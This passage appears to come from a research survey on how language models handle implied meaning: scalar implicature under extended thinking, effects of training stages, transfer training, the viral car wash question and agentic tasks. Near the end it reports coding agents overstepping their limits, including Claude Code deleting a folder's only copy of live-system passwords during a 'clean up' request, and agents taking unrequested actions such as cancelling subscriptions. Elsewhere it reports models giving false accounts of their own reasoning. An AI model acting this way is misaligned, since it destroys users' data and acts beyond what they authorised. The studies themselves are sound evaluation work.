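Stopping Qwen3-8B's thinking early had a very different effect. With a budget of 128 tokens, the non-literal reading of "some" rose by 37.2 points compared with no thinking. The gain shrank to 5.1 points at 512 tokens, and at 1,024 tokens the reading was 21.8 points below the no-thinking level. The non-literal reading of "or" rose by only 4 points at 128 tokens and then fell.

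These budgets end with a stock phrase telling the model that time is limited, which might itself encourage a quick everyday reading. Kou and colleagues therefore also used a method without the phrase. They cut off the model's full reasoning after 32 tokens, 64 tokens and so on, and made it answer at each point. The model read "some" as "not all" in 35.8% of the larger set of items with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens, and 1.1% at the end of the reasoning. The early rise is smaller than with the budgets, but the later fall is just as complete.

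One published reasoning text suggests how the model reaches its answer. The prompt is whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The reasoning starts with the fact that all elephants are mammals, which makes the sentence "technically correct", and then considers whether a more precise sentence would be better. It concludes that the description only has to be good, not the best, and leans towards yes. The reasoning touches on the sentence's oddness but gives more weight to its strict truth.

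In 67.4% of the Qwen3-8B texts about "some", the model gave the non-literal answer at one or more of the cuts and the literal answer at the end. Kou and colleagues call this pattern "entertain, then cancel". One non-literal answer at any of up to eight cuts is enough, so a model that switched between answers at random would often qualify. The average curves are better evidence. They also show that the early rise isn't universal, since in Qwen3-32B the non-literal reading only fell, mostly after the first 128 tokens.

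If the reading appears early on, a system could answer from it. Kou and colleagues tried this for questions about what a speaker of "some" or "or" believes, using the answer after 128 tokens. On the items where thinking had hurt accuracy most, accuracy rose from 1.2% to 20.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 2.2% to 8.1% for a DeepSeek model built on it. This is a weak remedy, since most of the lost readings were not recovered.

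### How far the result extends

Of 40 open models with thinking, 30 read "some" or "or" significantly more literally after thinking and passed further checks on the answer format. Chance alone would produce perhaps two such models. Five models showed no significant change, four became less literal, and one shifted only when the answers were yes and no. GPT-5's non-literal readings fell by 20.6 points for "some" and 18.8 for "or" from its lowest to its highest effort setting. GPT-5.4 shifted by 20 points on "or" but hardly at all on "some".

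This fits Morosi and colleagues' study, in which GPT-5 read "if" strictly logically. But thinking can't be the whole explanation there, because GPT-4o read "if" the same way without thinking.

DeepSeek-V4 is an exception. Thinking raised its rate of non-literal readings of "some" by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in the Flash version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 21.2 points on the same yes-or-no question. But "yes" is always the non-literal answer to that question, so a model that says "yes" more often after thinking would appear to draw more implicatures. Kou and colleagues checked for this in three ways: removing the speaker's sentence, rewording the question so that "no" became the non-literal answer, and offering three options without a yes or no label.

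Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" more often even with no sentence to interpret. Its non-literal readings fell by 13 points when "no" was the non-literal answer, and by about 10 with three options. Much of its apparent gain is therefore a drift towards "yes". GPT-5 also said "yes" more often with no sentence to interpret, so its shift towards literal readings happened despite that tendency. DeepSeek-V4 took only the yes-or-no version, so it is unclear whether it is a real exception.

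When "no" was the non-literal answer, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's non-literal readings by 22.7 points from near zero, so part of their fall in the main test is a drift towards "no". With three options, its non-literal readings still fell by 34 points for "some" and 13.8 for "or". But the three-option question asks whether "Not all boys play" must be true if "Some boys play" is true. This is a question about logic, and the correct answer is "it may be true or false". A model that gives this answer after thinking has followed the instructions and may still understand what the speaker meant. The yes-or-no question asks about the speaker's beliefs, so it tests pragmatic inference more directly, but a drift towards one answer can distort its results.

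Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues provide an independent check by running several models on ImplicatureX with thinking off and on. The table gives the percentage of implied beliefs that each model accepted in each setting.

| Model | "Some", off | "Some", on | Written dialogues, off | Written dialogues, on | Recorded conversations, off | Recorded conversations, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 80 | 33 | 35 | 42 | 38 |
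| Qwen3 14B | 89 | 59 | 67 | 53 | 42 | 42 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96 | 94 | 71 | 77 | 48 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 | 67 | 67 | 74 | 50 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89 | 83 | 76 | 81 | 44 | 44 |

With thinking, scores on "some" fell in all five models, although GPT-5.4's fell by only three items out of 46. Scores on dialogues rose in four of the five, mostly by a little, and scores on recorded conversations rose in none. Thinking therefore doesn't reliably help with situation-dependent meaning. Kou and colleagues found larger gains on tests in which the model chooses what a speaker meant, whereas in ImplicatureX it judges whether an interpretation is true. Thinking may make a model more reluctant to call something true when the speaker has only hinted at it.

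### The predictions that failed

Kou and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and what would count against them before the main runs. One important prediction held. Thinking reduced non-literal readings of words like "some" and "or", while accuracy on context-dependent meanings rose. In a statistical model of the Qwen3 results, the difference between the two groups was significant at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters but not at 32 billion. Several other predictions failed or held only in part.

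| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| More thinking produces more non-literal readings of "some" and "or" | They became rarer in most models |
| Non-literal readings fall across the whole set of scalar items | Qwen3-14B didn't change overall (+0.5 points), though "some" and "or" fell |
| Thinking makes small models more literal and large ones less | Qwen3-32B fell by 51.3 points on "some", more than Qwen3-8B |
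| Unrelated text before the question makes models more literal, as a memory load does for people | Qwen3-8B became more literal and Qwen3-14B less |
| Words such as "technically" come just before the switch to the literal reading | They did so in only 21% of the texts that switched |
| An opening sentence about the speaker's intention restores at least half of the lost readings | It restored 12.8 points out of 29.5 in Qwen3-8B |

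Kou and colleagues also planned four remedies in advance, including extra training on the model's own correct reasoning, and none passed its preliminary test. They devised the approach of answering from the first 128 tokens later. They know roughly where the reading changes but haven't found what triggers it. Words such as "technically" failed to explain the change, since they were more common in the texts that never switched, at 39%.

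### Default or effort

Kou and colleagues conclude that their results fit Levinson's default account better than Sperber and Wilson's effort account, under which more reasoning should have produced more "not all" readings.

The order of events resembles Levinson's account, but the result differs from it in two ways. A default should be what a listener assumes nearly every time, but Qwen3-8B without thinking read "some" as "not all" only about a third of the time. In Levinson's account, hearers also cancel a default because of what they know about the context. Nothing in "Some boys play" suggests that all of them do, so the model cancels the implicature for a reason that wouldn't persuade a human listener.

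The effort account explains the results for the first 128 tokens better than Levinson's does, since a little reasoning produced many more "not all" readings. It doesn't predict the later fall in those readings, but in Sperber and Wilson's theory a hearer stops once an interpretation makes the remark worth hearing. A model that writes hundreds more tokens has gone past that point, and the theory doesn't cover what a listener who kept going would conclude.

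Another experiment tested whether models use the implicature as people do. A listener who hears that some objects are broken can conclude that not all are if the speaker has checked every object, but not if the speaker has checked only a few. A panel of annotators followed this distinction in all 24 scenarios they judged. Most models made little use of it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was an exception, reading "some" non-literally 84 points more often when the speaker had checked everything. Thinking weakened this inference, and the gap shrank to 62.5 points at high effort.

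### Pragmatic skill at each stage of training

Developers usually pretrain a base model, train it on sample instructions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then train it to favour the better of two answers, usually as judged by people or another model (preference tuning). Ruis and colleagues had found that base models performed close to chance on indirect replies, and concluded that the type of fine-tuning mattered most. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models, including several from the Allen Institute for AI, which had released a version of each from every stage.

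In one item of their test, AltPrag, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The other could say yes and add that they have been slacking off, or could reply, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes. The model being tested has to explain the intention behind one of them and why a speaker might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations, and the researchers kept 650 of its 1,298 pairs after checking them by hand. GPT-4.1 scored each answer out of ten by comparing it with the reference explanation.

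Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 6. After preference tuning, scores were generally 8 or higher. When GPT-4.1 compared answers directly, the preference-tuned version of OLMo-2 7B beat the base version 89% of the time and the supervised version 80% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning usually helped too, but the base version of OLMo-2 32B beat its supervised version in 57% of comparisons.

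Better writing may account for some of these gains. Preference tuning teaches a model to produce answers that readers like, and GPT-4.1 may give high scores to clear, well-organised explanations that show no deeper understanding. Yu and colleagues' human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4.1, but good writing can sway people too.

They also reran Ruis and colleagues' yes-or-no test, which doesn't reward style. OLMo-2 base models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, and a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.8%. In the original study, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 57.7%. People scored 86%. The conflict therefore arises largely because the newer base models, which were trained on trillions of tokens of text, do better than chance without any fine-tuning. However, the underlying dialogues had been public since 2020, so newer models may have been pretrained on some of them.

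Kou and colleagues tested some of the same model families at each stage, with thinking off and a fixed four-example prompt. The table gives the percentage of "some" items that each model read as "not all" and its accuracy on Ruis and colleagues' indirect replies.

| Stage | OLMo-3 7B, "some" | OLMo-3 7B, replies | OLMo-2 7B, "some" | OLMo-2 7B, replies | Tülu-3 8B, "some" | Tülu-3 8B, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
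| Base | 75.6 | 67.0 | 43.6 | 69.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.7 | 76.8 | 42.3 | 73.3 | 46.2 | 76.5 |
| Preference tuning | 53.8 | 75.1 | 37.2 | 70.5 | 14.1 | 73.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.1 | 74.7 | 24.4 | 70.5 | 14.1 | 75.8 |

After pretraining, OLMo-2 7B hardly improved on the yes-or-no test of replies, but its explanations on AltPrag improved much more. Either the tuning mostly taught it to explain its answers, or the yes-or-no test is too coarse to detect what it learned. OLMo-3 gained about eight points on replies, but its readings of "some" became much more literal.

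The last stage rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Kou and colleagues had predicted that this stage would produce the literal reading of "some", since it rewards strictness, but it did not do so consistently. In Tülu-3 the "not all" reading dropped with preference tuning. In OLMo-3 it dropped with supervised training on reasoning texts, and applying reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to the base model left it at 78%. Training on reasoning texts can also have the opposite effect. A Qwen model trained on texts from DeepSeek's R1 read "some" as "not all" in 85.9% of items, compared with 41.0% for its base model. The developers' recipes also differ in many other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate a cause.

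### Training that carries over to other inferences

A model that learned only the surface cues of one kind of implicature should not improve on other kinds. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. They trained one version to give only the label, yes or no, and another to write a short piece of reasoning first. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasoning used for training, based on the question, the reply and the correct label. The researchers then tested their best model, Google's Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, on tasks it had not been trained on. The table gives F1 scores for the version trained by supervised fine-tuning.

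| Task | Untrained | Labels only | Reasoning and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | 17.4 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| Reference of words such as "here" and "you" | 15.8 | 4.3 | 69.3 |
| Figurative language, Fig-QA | 62.1 | 58.4 | 63.7 |
| Figurative language, FLUTE | 75.7 | 69.4 | 76.4 |
| Scalar implicature and presupposition, IMPPRES | 39.2 | 44.3 | 46.7 |

Sravanthi and colleagues report that training with reasoning improved scores by an average of 16.1 points over training on labels alone. That average includes a version trained by preference tuning, and it combines a gain of about one point on one group of tasks with a gain of 36 on another. It also overstates the method's benefit, because training on labels alone often made the model worse. Compared with the untrained model, training with reasoning added less than two points on figurative language. The gains on reference and presupposition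 were much larger, but the untrained scores were so low that the model may have been giving the same answer almost every time, and some of the improvement may come from the model no longer doing so. Sarcasm and metaphor remained common sources of error.

The method carried over less well to a stronger model. In 2026, Park and colleagues applied a version of it to Qwen3-8B, and accuracy on PragMega fell from 73.4% to 69.8%. Accuracy rose only on Ruis and colleagues' test, and the training data included an expanded version of that test. Tuning instead on a large set of social-reasoning questions lowered PragMega accuracy even more, to 67.5%.

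Their own method, PragReST, uses no human-labelled examples. The model writes thousands of short scenes with questions and intended answers, and keeps the half that it judges best. It then answers the questions under a prompt that tells it to compare what the speaker said with what they would probably have said if they had meant something else. This is close to Grice's example of the reference letter, where the reader wonders why the writer didn't mention the candidate's ability in philosophy. The model then trains on its successful answers without the prompt, and finally by reinforcement learning, where the reward is its own judgement of whether an answer is correct.

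Qwen3-14B improved from 82.7% to 86.5% on Ruis and colleagues' replies, and from 71.8% to 80.3% on metonymy. In metonymy, a speaker names one thing to mean a related one, such as "Downing Street" for the British government. Both final scores match the human estimates. To test whether the comparison with alternatives mattered, Park and colleagues repeated the procedure with a general instruction to reason about meaning. The model then reached 84.3% and 76.2%, so roughly half of each gain came from practising on pragmatic questions.

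On PragMega, errors from literal readings fell from 30 to 15 and errors from missed intentions fell from 40 to 22, but inferences that went beyond the evidence did not become less common. *DRInQ* found the same over-reading in larger models. Teaching a model to look for hidden meanings may do little to stop it from inferring too much.

Because PragReST trains on scenes covering many types of implied meaning, PragMega is a fairly easy test of transfer. Kou and colleagues ran a harder test, giving the 8-billion-parameter version the "some" and "or" items with full thinking. It read "some" as "not all" 19% of the time and "or" as "not both" 21% of the time, while the original Qwen3-8B almost never did either. Both rates are still lower than the original model's with thinking off. Accuracy on indirect replies stayed about the same, at 82%.

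Prompts can change how models interpret language without any training. Sato and colleagues gave six models a summary of either Grice's theory or Sperber and Wilson's, and used the same prompt for all five types of PragMega item without naming the type. Grice's theory helped every model, with gains from 3.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 9.6 for Microsoft's Phi-4, and irony improved most. Sperber and Wilson's theory didn't help Llama 3.1 8B, and it helped the other models about as much as Grice's or slightly less, perhaps because the models' training data contained more about Grice. Step-by-step instructions in *DRInQ* also helped, with much larger gains for small models than for large ones.

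Kou and colleagues changed how Qwen3.5-9B interpreted "some" by opening its reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. The model then read "some" as "not all" in 44.9% of items, compared with 1.3% when it reasoned freely and 39.7% with thinking off. A neutral sentence of the same length, asking for careful reasoning, raised the rate only to 11.5%. Extra thinking therefore doesn't necessarily make a model literal, and its effect depends partly on whether the reasoning starts from the speaker's intention or from the words.

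## Tasks in which the model must act on what was meant

In nearly all the tests described so far, a model chooses, labels or judges an interpretation. Users see only the replies an assistant writes or the files it changes, and a model that picks the right meaning from a list may still respond to the literal words. Researchers have looked for such gaps by giving models remarks to answer, structures to build and everyday tasks to carry out.

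### Replying to non-literal remarks

*Is the Pope Catholic?* (Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) turns four of Hu and colleagues' tasks (indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims and metaphor) into a conversation test. The model reads a story and one character's non-literal remark, then writes the other character's reply. In one story, Annie asks how many books Kelly plans to read over the summer, and Kelly claims to have a list of a million.

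To score the replies, GPT-4 wrote two plain versions of each conversation. In one, Kelly says outright that she wants to read a lot, and in the other she really does have a list of a million books. A reply counted as right if GPT-4 judged it closer to Annie's reply in the first version than to her reply in the second, so guessing would give 50%. Five open chat models of the time (three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B) scored 50% to 55% on average. They did best on indirect requests and worse than chance on flouted maxims. For example, when one character was discussing a bad date and the other remarked on the pleasant day, the models missed the attempt to change the subject. They did better on flouted maxims when they could choose the speaker's intention from a list.

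For these models, choosing the right meaning did not predict a suitable reply. The size of the gap is uncertain because the scoring is rough. "That's quite an ambitious reading list" counts as a literal reply to Kelly, but a friend might say it to play along with the exaggeration. Nine students checked Mistral's replies, and any two of them agreed about 80% of the time. Nobody measured how often replies written by people would be scored as suitable.

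Yerukola and colleagues also varied how much help the model got. Mistral reached 60% when it had to spell out the speaker's intention before replying, and 75% when the prompt stated the true intention. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out the intention. The remaining errors may come from failing to use the stated intention or from the scoring.

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, tested whether users notice the benefit of giving a model a short definition of the type of prompt it is answering. They wrote 30 prompts of three types: hints that the user wants information, hints that the user wants guidance (such as a complaint about a slow laptop), and expressions of feeling. Five models, from GPT-4o to Llama 2 7B, answered every prompt with and without the definition. On five-point scales, 84 people rated the replies written with the definition as more relevant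 and better overall. The gains ranged from 0.07 to 0.4 points and were smallest for hints that the user wants information.

In a follow-up, 29 people compared pairs of replies side by side and preferred the one written with the definition in 67.6% of 290 choices. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because Hota and Jokinen chose the ten pairs from those that earlier raters had scored more than two points apart.

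The researchers supplied the type, so the models did not have to detect it. In a separate test of detection, GPT-4o agreed with most people's choice of type on 26 of the 30 prompts, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16, Llama 2 7B on 15 and GPT-3.5 on 10, the number expected from guessing among three types. An assistant that had to identify the type itself would sometimes follow the wrong definition, and the study did not measure how much that would hurt. People also found the types hard to tell apart, with an agreement, corrected for chance, of only 0.41.

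### The same items as judge and as producer

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models as both producers and judges on the same items. One task uses German questions that take something false for granted. As producer, the model has to reject the false assumption in its answer, and as judge, it has to say whether somebody else's answer rejects it. Another task tests the choice of words such as "the" or "a", since "a sun" is odd when there is only one. In the last task, a set of logic puzzles, the model either completes a conclusion or judges whether one follows.

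Many models were better at judging answers than at producing them. Mistral 7B rejected the false assumption in 2% of its answers on one set of questions but judged over 30% of answers correctly. Qwen3-14B was 56 points more accurate at judging word choices than at making them. The newest models broke this pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but scored 14 and 18 points lower as judges, and GPT-5 was perfect in both roles on the logic puzzles. A model's judging score can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well it produces answers.

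Judging is easier than producing in one respect on the false-assumption task, because the judge's prompt states the false assumption while the producer has to notice it, which may be the hardest part.

Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether a model that judged an item correctly had handled the same item correctly as producer. For word choice, the link was mostly absent or reversed. For false assumptions, GPT-4o showed a strong link. It had rejected the assumption in 97% of the items it judged correctly, compared with 3% of those it misjudged. This may not show that one skill serves both roles. If GPT-4o was judging its own earlier answers, as the design suggests, it would get almost the same result by labelling every answer a rejection, because each label would be correct exactly when the answer had been a rejection.

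The study does not cover implicature, and Sieker and Zarrieß warn that their findings may not extend to it.

### Dropping an inference that turns out wrong

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on a block-building game called Build What I Mean. In this game, the model has to learn from its mistakes that one speaker's hints are unreliable, whereas in the cancellation test by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, the speaker openly takes the implicature back.

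Two speakers each give 20 instructions, of which eight are complete and 12 leave out either the colour or the number of blocks. If someone asks for a stack of three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside it, a builder will naturally make the second stack blue as well. Such guesses are always right with a speaker called Pragmatic Pia, but wrong for eight of the 12 incomplete instructions from the other speaker, Literal Lisa. After each attempt, the model learns what the speaker wanted.

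In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each attempt. All three made the natural guess for Pia without prompting 89% to 98% of the time. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower and Claude's only 0.1 lower. Confidence on complete instructions stayed high with both speakers. So GPT-5.1 and Gemini, at least, distinguished what Lisa had said from what they had inferred, and lowered their confidence only in the inference.

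In the second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. The table gives the average number of questions per block of 20 instructions and the overall accuracy.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
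| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

The best strategy is to guess when Pia's instructions are incomplete and to ask when Lisa's are. A builder who made no other mistakes would earn 340 points that way, 280 by asking about every incomplete instruction, and 240 by always making the natural guess. GPT-5.1 had adjusted its confidence the most, but it almost never asked. Gemini asked Lisa about every incomplete instruction, but it also lost nearly 60 points by asking Pia unnecessary questions. Afterwards, all the models reported that Pia was easier to follow, but they said this was because Lisa left out information more often, which was false.

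This is good evidence that a model can register a speaker's unreliability and still not act on it. The comparison with people is weaker. The half of the participants who asked any questions did so for about 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, but they received no answers. The other half never asked, much like GPT-5.1, though they had less to gain from asking.

### False, irrelevant and excessive instructions

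*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses another building task. Three "Directors" each see one side of a Lego structure and tell a Builder, who sees none of the sides, what to place or remove. Models play all the roles, and each game lasts 20 turns. Some games start with a partly built structure, so the useful measure is how much of the structure the team adds.

A single GPT-4.1-mini that could see all three sides raised completion of the structure by 62 percentage points, to 92%. When it instead followed instructions from Directors who could also see everything, the team gained only 10 points. With the sides kept private, the gain was about 6 points. Prompting the Builder to consider whether each instruction was true, relevant, clear and suitably informative raised the gain to about 9 points, but only when the Builder could also use a tool that previewed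 the effect of each move. With GPT-5.4-mini as the Directors, the extra prompt made no significant difference.

VanderHoeven and colleagues then sorted the instructions by which of Grice's maxims they broke.

| Maxim | How the instruction broke it | Effect on the Builder's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Wrong colour, size or layer | More failed moves, the largest effect |
| Relation | Asked for changes to a side that was already finished | More failed moves |
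| Quantity | Too long | More failed moves for GPT-4.1-mini, no clear effect for GPT-5.4-mini |
| Manner | Two instructions in one turn | Almost none |

Both Builder models usually recovered from ambiguous instructions, and the stronger one usually recovered from excess detail too, but neither recovered well from false or irrelevant instructions. VanderHoeven and colleagues had predicted this order of difficulty. An ambiguous instruction still contains the right move, whereas a false one may describe an impossible move.

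The result provides little evidence about how models handle hidden meaning, because the Directors broke Grice's maxims by accident rather than flouting them to imply something. The analysis also counted requests for clarification as failed moves, although asking is a sensible response to an instruction that can't be right. The results therefore don't distinguish a Builder that noticed a false instruction and questioned it from one that made a wrong move.

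### Walk or drive to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media in which a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away (100 in some versions) and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four assistants in the original post recommended walking. The user states the goal, but the listener has to infer what it requires and give that more weight than the short distance.

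Model tests soon followed. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026), 42 of the models answered "walk" on a single try. Opper also put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them chose "drive". IBM reports that some people online took the failure as proof that AI isn't intelligent, while others blamed the question for being unclear. The second group has a point. In Gricean terms, listeners expect a question to be worth asking, and the answer to this one is obvious if the car is at home, so a cooperative listener may look for a situation in which walking makes sense.

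A wrong answer shows that a model can miss the requirement in this wording, but not how often it misses such requirements, or why. A right answer proves even less, because a model may simply favour driving, or may have seen the viral question in training. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore first varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. A model that understood the requirement would prefer driving at every distance, but the preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Wanting to wash the car only moved the whole curve towards driving. Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, gpt-oss-120b, answered correctly because it had little preference for walking in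 the first place.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a word or two. In each pair, only one version has a hidden requirement that calls for the less convenient option. In one pair, the first question involves a couch and the second a lamp, which a person can carry. The table shows how often some of the models, tested in July 2026, chose the less convenient option in each version.

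| Model or group | Requirement present | Requirement absent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

All ten models in the full test assumed a requirement that did not exist more often than they overlooked a real one. A model with that habit would do well on a test that asked only the car wash question. Models still fairly often overlooked the requirement that an object be at the destination. On those items, GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tyres fitted, models chose driving 46% of the time on average. So by mid-2026 only some models had stopped making the car wash mistake. Published scores for newer models are scarce.

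*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of them and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers kept items that had fooled a strong model. Noticing the problem often did not change a model's response. GLM-5.1 recognised that the request was impossible but went along with it anyway in 44% of cases, and avoided the trap in only 27%.

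Prompts can get models to answer the viral car wash question correctly without improving much else. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving when asked the bare question, but did so in 85% of 20 trials when the prompt made it state the situation and the task first. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving 100% of the time when the same technique was used alone, but 0% and 30% of the time when it was placed inside two longer prompts. In the 30% condition, seven of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those recommended driving. Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved a model's ability to tell the paired versions apart, with a gain of four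 points.

### Missed hints and imposed meanings

*AURA* (2026) tested agents on 100 queries whose wording hides what the user needs to know, scoring from 0 to 1 how well each reply met the hidden need. An agent that handled the queries literally averaged 0.22. Ordinary reasoning and tool use raised the average to 0.73, and an added step for inferring the user's intention raised it a little further, to 0.80. Users hint at what they need in many ways, though. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a test of email agents, uses at least ten, including wondering aloud whether the reader happens to know something and remarking that an email leaves a point open.

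An agent that misses an unstated wish can do damage. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks, mostly built around iPhone functions, in which the user leaves something important unsaid. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose active projects or files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The test is harsh because one missed requirement fails the task and the researchers discarded tasks that every leading model had passed.

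Some of the unstated requirements are debatable. When a user at a medical appointment asks the phone not to disturb them, the test may require the agent to let emergency contacts through. Many users would be grateful, but others would wonder why the phone rang after they had silenced it. An agent that learns to fill in such gaps is over-reading requests, as *DRInQ* found models do with questions, and it also acts on its interpretation.

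In one scenario in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The agent understood that the user wanted a tidy folder, but it interpreted "clean up" far more broadly than the user meant.

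A plain statement of what the agent may touch seems to prevent many unrequested actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which reviews the study, reports that removing that statement from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0% to 17.1%. The review suggests that the agent matches the statement's wording instead of inferring limits from the task. That is possible, but the statement also gives the agent information, and a human contractor would probably overstep more often without it. Researchers would need to know how people behave in the same scenarios to tell the two explanations apart.

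An agent can misread even a stock phrase. "Can you cancel this subscription?" is usually a request, but a user comparing contracts may only want to know whether cancelling is possible. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) catalogues agent failures, including cases in which agents responded to a request for information by taking an action with consequences. Misreading the subscription question would lose one mark in a multiple-choice test, but an agent that made the same mistake could cancel the user's subscription. If the agent instead mistook a real request for a question, the user would only need to send another message.

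Asking is often the easiest way to find out what the user meant, but the building game shows that models don't reliably ask when it would help. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) grades agents higher if they ask before going beyond the task. An agent can also act first and tell the user how to undo the change, but only if the change is reversible. Extra actions that the user isn't told about count against the agent. Under those rules, the agent in the clean-up scenario could have deleted the rubbish without asking first, but it should have asked about the passwords.
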